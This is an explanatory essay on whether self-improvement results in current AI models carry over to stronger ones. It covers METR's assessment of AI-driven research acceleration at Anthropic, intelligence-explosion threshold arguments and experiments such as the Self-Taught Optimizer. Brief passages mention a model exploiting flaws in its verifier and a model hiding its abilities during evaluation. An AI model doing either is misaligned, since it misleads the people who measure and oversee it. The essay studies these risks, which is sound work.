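# What evidence of self-improvement in current AI models says about more capable ones

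## What counts as evidence of self-improvement, and what it means for it to carry over

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. People wrote about it long before any machine could attempt it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces this history and includes a more modest attempt, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO generated and tested its own rules of thumb for solving problems, but its success depended heavily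 on a person who read the output and discarded the unhelpful rules.

Parts of self-improvement are already ordinary engineering. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Researchers also run controlled experiments on how far a model can improve itself or carry out AI research. These experiments can only test existing models, but their readers mostly want to know about future ones. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, an undated forum post, describes the hope that if the returns to self-improvement stay steady across scale, measurements on small, harmless models could forecast what later ones will do.

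Writers disagree on how much the term "self-improvement" should cover. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a wider definition, which includes AI contributions to AI research as long as the better systems that result contribute more in turn. No publicly disclosed system appears to meet the narrow definition. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found none that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Under the wider definition, self-improvement is a matter of degree and has probably begun. The wider definition is more useful for weighing evidence because it lets an experiment count as weak or strong evidence of self-improvement.

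*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement, which is useful for assessing evidence. In the weak form, a system improves within a fixed procedure, and the returns shrink. In the strong form, the procedure that makes the improvements also improves. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

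### Three processes under one name

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers and complained that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" conflate things that differ enormously in ambition and risk. Asking which part of the system changes clears up much of the confusion. An AI agent has a base model (the trained network) and a scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the network acts). Ren and colleagues write the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold.

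Training a model on its own outputs changes its parameters, $\theta$. Suppose a model attempts thousands of mathematics problems that come with an answer key. A program keeps the worked solutions that end in the right answer, developers train the model on them, and the improved model attempts the problems again. STaR, which Chen and colleagues count among the field's seminal works, works this way.

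An agent that improves by rewriting its own scaffold changes the software around the network ($\Sigma$) but not the network itself ($\theta$). *ReSI* (2026) gives the example of AIDE², which applies this idea to agents that do AI research. Each rewritten agent that passes the test becomes the starting point for the next round of edits.

AI systems also do part of a laboratory's research on the next model. In this case, the whole laboratory, including its people, produces a new network, and the old one need not change its own parameters. Anthropic has a standard test of one piece of this work. With every release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to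 make the code four times as fast. A laboratory can use faster training code, but this small-scale test does not itself produce a successor to Claude.

All of these processes need a verifier, which is whatever judges whether a proposed change is an improvement. It can be a test, a score, a person or the model itself. (Chen and colleagues use the word more strictly, for checkers that come with guarantees.) The answer key is a verifier, and so is the stopwatch together with the correctness checks. The choice of verifier can determine whether there is any improvement to report. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, with nine language models and seven language pairs, in which models revised draft translations. Fluency, style and terminology got better, but faithfulness to the original improved less, and unevenly. The same revisions would have counted as a clear gain if judged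 on style, but might have shown very little if judged on accuracy.

### A result belongs to a combination

For a given task and verifier, the outcome of a test depends on at least four things:

$$\text{result} = f(\text{base model},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{budget},\ \text{restrictions})$$

Budget covers computing time, money and the number of attempts. Restrictions are deliberate limits a developer puts on what a model does in some field, or on who may use it. Elicitation is the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, budget or further training.

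Published results often leave much of this out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on or off. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. They argue that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. If nine aspects of a set-up each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the losses multiply, they calculate that 39% remains. They concede that real losses interact and can partly make up for one another, so the figure only illustrates how modest handicaps compound.

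Transfer means using a result from one combination to infer what another would do. Most readers of self-improvement experiments want to transfer the results to a later model, which may perform very differently. On Anthropic's code test, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. Anyone who had applied the Opus 4 figure to Claude in general would have been off by a factor of 17 within a year.

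Evidence from one model family may not carry over to another, because another developer's network has different training data and strengths. Even two models with the same overall score can differ on the one skill that an experiment requires. In transfer to another scaffold, the network stays the same and the software around it changes. People can build better software long after a model's release, so the ability that testers measured at release is not a permanent property of the network. The last kind of transfer is from a restricted model to the same model without its limits. The parameters may be identical, but it is unclear how much of a low score came from refusals or blocked access rather than inability.

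Everyday claims combine several of these. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that runs GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. A news headline then announces that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. The headline writer has extended the result to later models, other model families and better scaffolds all at once, probably without noticing.

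### Successes, failures and gains

A valid success proves that a combination can do the task. A failure proves only that this combination did not. The reason is easiest to see if one writes a base model's capability as the best result it could reach with any scaffold and any budget, and no restrictions in force:

$$C(\text{model}) = \max_{\text{scaffold},\ \text{budget}} f(\text{model},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{budget},\ \text{none})$$

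Nobody can try every scaffold, so a test can give only a lower bound on $C$. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

Failed tests are still some evidence of inability, and they are stronger evidence the harder the testers tried to get the model to succeed. To support a conclusion of inability, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that testers document how they elicited the model's abilities, keep transcripts of individual runs and submit both to independent review. If the model still fails after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, that is added evidence that it was not hiding its ability. The paper notes that even fine-tuning can miss latent abilities. A null result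 from one afternoon with a bare model has almost none of this support.

The success must also be valid. It is weak evidence of self-improvement if the model had seen the answers in training, if it exploited a flaw in the verifier, or if a person did the hard part.

Even a sound success can fail to carry over, often because the later task is of a different kind. In the code test, Anthropic sets both the goal and the measure of success in advance. There is no such measure for deciding which experiment deserves a laboratory's computing time, and Anthropic itself reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. A 52-fold speed-up is therefore strong evidence about optimising code but much weaker evidence about running a research programme.

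A less obvious failure is that the agents' ability is real but the method they discover doesn't work elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic reported that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The agents' success is still evidence that they can search for methods under those conditions, but recursive self-improvement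 also requires the method to work on the next large model.

A self-improvement experiment measures a gain, the difference between a score before and a score after, and gains carry over to stronger models less reliably than scores do. A stronger model from the same developer can usually solve the problems a current model can, but a method that raises the current model's score by ten points may produce a larger or smaller gain in the stronger one. The gain may be smaller because the stronger model already does unprompted what the method taught the weaker one, or because it has little or no room left to improve on the benchmark. The gain may be larger if the weaker model could not follow its own feedback well enough to benefit from it and the stronger one can.

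### Scales for "more capable"

Comparing models' capabilities requires a common scale. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose page *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents it as a single scale for comparing models over time. Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to measure how far published studies lag behind the frontier. They explain that a score of 150 corresponds to GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, and they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the AECI to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving, and warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate real progress.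 A single score also hides how a model's abilities differ across tasks, which matters when the question is about research and most of the benchmarks measure something else.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in far less than twelve hours, or take longer. Citing this measure, Anthropic puts the horizon on software tasks at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR could determine only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research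 were also getting harder to measure.

People draw three different conclusions about stronger models from much the same evidence. The first is that present trends can be extended. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how soon superintelligence would follow if the current acceleration compounds. The second is that self-improvement takes off only above some threshold of ability, so results from models below it are a poor guide to models above it. The third is that success on tasks with checkable answers does not show an ability to do research, because a researcher must first decide what is worth checking.

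## The case for extending present trends

People who want to extend present trends argue from a series of models measured on the same scale. A result from one model is weak evidence about the next, but a series also shows how results change as models improve. Each generation of Claude scores higher than the one before, and Anthropic's researchers use new models for AI research as soon as they have them, often before public release. Since late 2025 the scores have been rising faster than they used to, and faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The most obvious remaining cause is the work that the models themselves now do. Outside evaluators looked for something that would soon stop this process and did not find it. On this view, we can expect the next model to speed up research more than the current one does, even if we don't know in detail how it will happen.

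Nearly all the public evidence for this argument comes from one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they did not ask to. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

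METR had reasons to expect little acceleration in AI progress. Progress depends heavily on growing compute and has diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

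That conclusion is a judgement, but it rests partly on a calculation that outsiders can follow. METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{AECI points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{AECI points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that redraws METR's chart, puts the later slope at about 29 points a year. The earlier slope must then have been about 15 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the past year's gain.

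The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the construction of the scale. The scale has no natural unit, so whether a move from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150 depends on what one assumes about the difficulty of the tasks in between. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

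All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence that progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much. But the amount matters a great deal when extending the trend. From a base of 15 points a year, acceleration by a factor of 1.1 adds 33 points in two years, while a factor of 2.9 adds 87.

### Why public models alone do not show it

An outsider who plotted only released models could reasonably have missed the change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. These results look like the old trend plus one exceptional model, and Mythos may have been exceptional simply because it was bigger, since it belongs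 to a larger model family than Opus.

After a one-off jump, new models score a constant distance above the old trend line. If the slope has instead changed from 15 points a year to 29, that distance grows by about 7 points every six months. A single high score fits either explanation, so we need scores from several later models to tell them apart.

Anthropic had those later models but had not released them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. METR's data included the date on which most Anthropic employees got access to each model. That date is more useful here than a launch date because a model can start to speed up research as soon as researchers get it. Adding the unreleased models to the chart made a lasting change in the trend more plausible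 than a one-time jump. thezvi, who had always doubted the single-jump reading, concedes that it was valid based on public models alone but argues that the internal models have now ruled it out.

A combination of the two is also possible, as dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. If part of the gain came from a larger model family, Anthropic would have to build a still larger one to repeat that part, whereas a steeper slope would continue for as long as its causes last. There are too few models to tell which explanation is right, and some of them may not be independent data points. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks each pair consists of different versions of the same underlying network.

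METR's regular testing, like any other outsider's, misses models that aren't public. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, drew on evaluations of public models when they reported later in November on abilities relevant to AI research.

### Anthropic's own figures

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though not yet by a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

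In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a release. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. The underlying pace may have been much the same throughout, with more data available for each estimate, even though the figures rose from 1.5 to 1.7 to METR's 1.9. The Opus figure is only a lower bound, and METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR added data from newer unreleased models, as Infobae reported.

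On the day METR published its findings, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a fuller company analysis "in the coming weeks", which will cover where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling more dangerous models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

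Under that policy, a doubling has practical consequences. Cotra explains that to meet the threshold for what Anthropic calls dramatically accelerated progress, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of research rather than compute or other inputs. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's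 early warning threshold.

Cotra's conclusion depends on the baseline. The policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the present rate of 29 would be about 1.45 times as fast, well short of double.

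### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster rise in scores supports the argument only if AI is the cause. The part of the rise that comes from using AI in research is called the AI-attributable acceleration, and nobody can measure it directly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute may well have kept growing, but the old trend already included steady growth, so compute could explain the steeper slope only if its growth had sped up.

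METR relied on judgement for the other causes. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. A simple 80/20 split of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI adds about 0.7 to the old pace and everything else about 0.2. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the split. One researcher said that colleagues once passed over some experiments because coding a single idea could take them two days, and that with AI help they now test many more. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

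New training methods may also help explain the break in the trend after October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several trend curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented these models without help from AI. Developers were already selling them before October 2025, so their arrival alone cannot explain the later break, but it could explain part of it if developers were still learning how to get the most out of them.

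Anthropic employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. For example, a researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run to finish.

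METR (2026) got more modest answers from a survey in May. Respondents thought that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. On one consistently worded question, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. This apparent upward trend relies on a recollection for 2025 and a prediction for 2027. METR also saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers.

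METR had been just as sceptical of a staff survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found in its May review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR described something close to this at Anthropic in November.

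The amount of code that researchers produce is harder evidence than their impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a personal note that others at METR dispute, argued that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and he disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. A textbook production function, which need not be one of Kwa's own models, shows how eight times the code might yield only about twice the research. Let output $Y$ depend on code $C$ and all other work $W$:

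$$Y = C^{\alpha}\,W^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of coding in research. If $W$ stays fixed and $C$ grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of $8^{\alpha}$, which is 2 if coding has a weight of one third and about 2.8 if it has a weight of one half. The assumption about verbosity is the weak point, since an agent that writes three lines where a person would write one inflates the line count without doing more research. Even if each researcher's output has doubled, the company's progress may not have, because progress also depends on compute for experiments.

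### Benchmarks and real research work

Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, because the AECI measures easily verified tasks, METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. METR also said the AECI could underestimate the acceleration, because its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

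OpenAI's published figures on tasks that its agents do in-house offer a partial check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported at the time that people had still needed to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so those successes overstate what the agents could do alone.

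In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses newer data from OpenAI, along with data from Google, to challenge the benchmark trends. He argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's time horizons would predict, or than the forecast *AI 2027* projected. He thinks the gap arises because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and these are tidier than the work researchers actually face.

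Naam has a strong case against treating a benchmark trend as a trend in research ability. He does not refute METR's assessment, which concerned well-specified tasks at a different company. He used little or no Anthropic data because, he says, Anthropic has not released any of comparable detail. Real work is also hard to use as a measure. As agents improve, staff may give them harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate at a given task length can stay flat even though the agents are getting better. Separating these effects would require giving successive models the same research questions. Shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the questions of unpublished papers, could do this.

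### How far the line can go

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring what people want to extrapolate. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, based on ratings made by its own models. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from this data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

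Six months of data can support dates for near-automation that are most of a year apart, depending on the curve used to extend the trend. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which, drawn through the same two points, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% about four months later. Both curves assume that researchers can hand over the rest of their work as readily as the first quarter, although they probably delegated the easiest parts first.

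Other extrapolations start from the doubled pace of progress. If the pace stays where it is, the next twelve months will bring another two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the acceleration compounds, progress will be far faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next such stretch would take a year, the one after it six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many stretches would fit into two years. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's chart supports a steeper line much better than it supports compounding, because one change of slope cannot show that the slope will change again. METR did say that its estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

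Even the steeper trend will continue only if no bottleneck stops it. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in the result. A search that finds no bottleneck, like a test that finds no ability in a model, is only as convincing as it is thorough. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

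Readers cannot judge how thorough the review was, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped, midway through the work, a planned check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders can redraw the AECI chart and argue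 about its slope, as dprkay did, but they cannot see most of METR's reasons for thinking that the slope will last.

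## The case for a capability threshold, and experiments that change only the model

Extending a trend assumes that the next model will differ from the present one only by degree. Some writers instead think there is a threshold of ability below which a model gains little or nothing from trying to improve itself, and above which it can use each gain to improve itself further. If they are right, a failed experiment on a current model is poor evidence about the next one, and a small gain may be poor evidence too.

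The idea of a capability threshold goes back to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Ren and colleagues quote his remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He added, "It is hard to say how close we are to this threshold". *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage.

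### Returns above and below one

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument a simple mathematical form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, his model borrows from nuclear fission, where everything depends on how many new neutrons each collision releases. In the case of intelligence, let $k$ be the number of further units of intelligence that a system can produce with one extra unit. An initial gain of one unit then leads to another $k$ units, those lead to $k^2$, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total is finite:

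$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, the initial unit of improvement eventually grows to a total of two, and with $k = 0.9$ it grows to ten. With $k = 1$, every round adds the same amount, and above 1 the growth is exponential. A system with $k = 0.95$ and one with $k = 1.05$ may have almost the same abilities today, but only the second keeps improving indefinitely.

The forum post adds that $k$ need not be constant, because the returns may depend on how intelligent the system already is. The threshold is then the level of intelligence at which $k$ passes 1. According to the post, the known scaling laws point to a $k$ below 1, since each further increase in performance takes ever more compute and data, but scaling could still carry a model across some threshold that makes stronger self-improvement possible.

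In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead placed the critical point at what he calls the crossover, when the system itself takes over from people in supplying most of the effort that goes into improving it. In his account, the speed of improvement equals that effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. After the crossover, each gain in ability also increases the effort available for the next. METR's guess about Anthropic implies that AI accounts for a little over a third of the company's present pace of progress, which is short of the crossover. The true share could be higher, since the old pace may already have included some help from AI.

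### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will normally come before one that is great at it. Developers would use the mediocre version because it was already useful, and this would speed up progress before the better one arrived. As a result, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

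People who expect a threshold often point out that chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains, yet only humans built an industrial civilisation. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain in that ability was available as soon as selection began to favour it. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, and he thought they would make the easy gains along the way.

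A harder objection is that automating the last part of the work could speed up research far more than automating the rest. If AI does 90% of research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and once people have nothing left to do, they no longer limit its speed. Christiano answered that developers would hand over the final tasks before AI matched people at them, as soon as they preferred somewhat worse work from a machine to waiting for a person. By the time people left the process altogether, they would be improving its output only modestly.

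The dispute is partly about how large the steps between models are. If $k$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 over three generations, an initial unit of improvement grows to 2 units in the first generation, 5 in the second and 20 in the third, and anyone measuring this gets plenty of warning. If a single training run takes $k$ from 0.3 to 1.2, the last model before the explosion turns one unit into about 1.4, which looks unremarkable. The acceleration that METR described at Anthropic resembles the partial, visible version that Christiano expected to come first, but it doesn't rule out a large step later.

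### How smooth change can produce a threshold

A threshold does not require any ability to jump. Suppose that in each round a system proposes one change to itself and a verifier accepts or rejects it. The expected gain per round is

$$E = p\,t\,g - (1-p)\,f\,h$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the proposed change is good, $t$ is the rate at which the verifier accepts good changes, and $f$ is the rate at which it accepts bad ones. An accepted good change brings a gain of $g$, and an accepted bad change does harm of $h$. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $g = h = 1$.

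| Model | $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Expected gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.28 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | +0.015 |
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.30 |

The middle model is exactly halfway between the others on every ability, and its expected gain is almost zero. Rearranging the formula shows what a model needs in order to gain at all:

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{h}{g}$$

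The weak model proposes four bad changes for every good one, so to improve overall, its verifier would have to accept good changes more than four times as readily as bad ones. It accepts them only 1.2 times as readily. The strong model proposes 1.5 bad changes for every good one, and its verifier accepts good changes nine times as readily as bad ones. The effects of better proposals and better checking multiply, so a moderate improvement in both can turn a steady loss into a steady gain.

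In experiments, the change may look more abrupt than it is. Experimenters usually run several rounds, which multiplies the difference between a small loss and a small gain. They also tend to discard a new version that scores worse on a final test, so every model below the threshold appears to gain nothing, and the results stay flat until they suddenly rise. The middle model is the mediocre self-improver of Christiano's argument, but its gain of 0.015 per round could easily go undetected in a few noisy runs.

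If the verifier never accepts a bad change, $f$ is zero and the harm disappears from the formula. Any model that sometimes proposes a good change then gains on average, though very slowly if $p$ is tiny. Such thresholds should therefore matter most where a model must judge its own work.

The threshold in this formula is also lower than Yudkowsky's. A model can improve in every round while $k$ stays well below 1, with each gain smaller than the last. A positive gain in an experiment shows that the method works, which is necessary for runaway growth but far from sufficient.

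### The same method with stronger and weaker models

The Self-Taught Optimizer, an experiment from 2023, tests the threshold idea almost directly. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for improved versions, and returns the one that scores best. They then ran the program on its own code. The score of an improver $I$ was the average quality of the solutions it produced:

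$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of tasks, $s$ is the starting solution to a task, $u$ is the function that scores it, and $L$ is the language model. Only the scaffold changes from round to round, so one can replace $L$ without changing the rest of the method.

In the main task, a program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the example labels are wrong. In five independent runs with GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The average fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%.

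Before self-improvement, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, 65% to 61%. GPT-4 tended to write more ambitious solutions, such as a small neural network, which ran out of time. The starting scores would therefore have been a bad predictor of which model could improve its own scaffold.

GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. Sometimes it proposed a strategy, such as replacing strings at random in a small share of the lines, that did little damage to a short solution but a lot to the improver's own longer code. In the formula's terms, $h$ was larger than $g$, because a damaged improver also makes the next round worse. When most of its proposals did harm, the process could settle on an improver that returned the original solution unchanged, and improvement stopped. Mixtral declined more gradually because most of its changes were harmless, such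 as better documentation.

This comparison is good evidence that the same method can help one model and hurt another, but it covers only three models and one puzzle, so it is poor evidence of where the threshold lies. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so we cannot tell which of them made the difference. Zelikman and colleagues also thought that a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might make up for some of a weaker model's limitations, in which case the threshold would depend on the scaffold and budget as well as the model.

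### Size within a model family

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested many more models. Their question was whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones well enough to learn from them. For each problem, the model wrote 128 answers and then rated each one. They kept the highly rated answers and compared their accuracy with the accuracy of the full set. The difference is the generation-verification gap. If $J$ is accuracy, $f$ is now the model, and $f_{\text{kept}}$ stands for the answers that pass the model's own filter, then

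$$\text{gap} = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f)$$

A model trained on the filtered answers would improve by about this much if the training worked well. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so they also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement.

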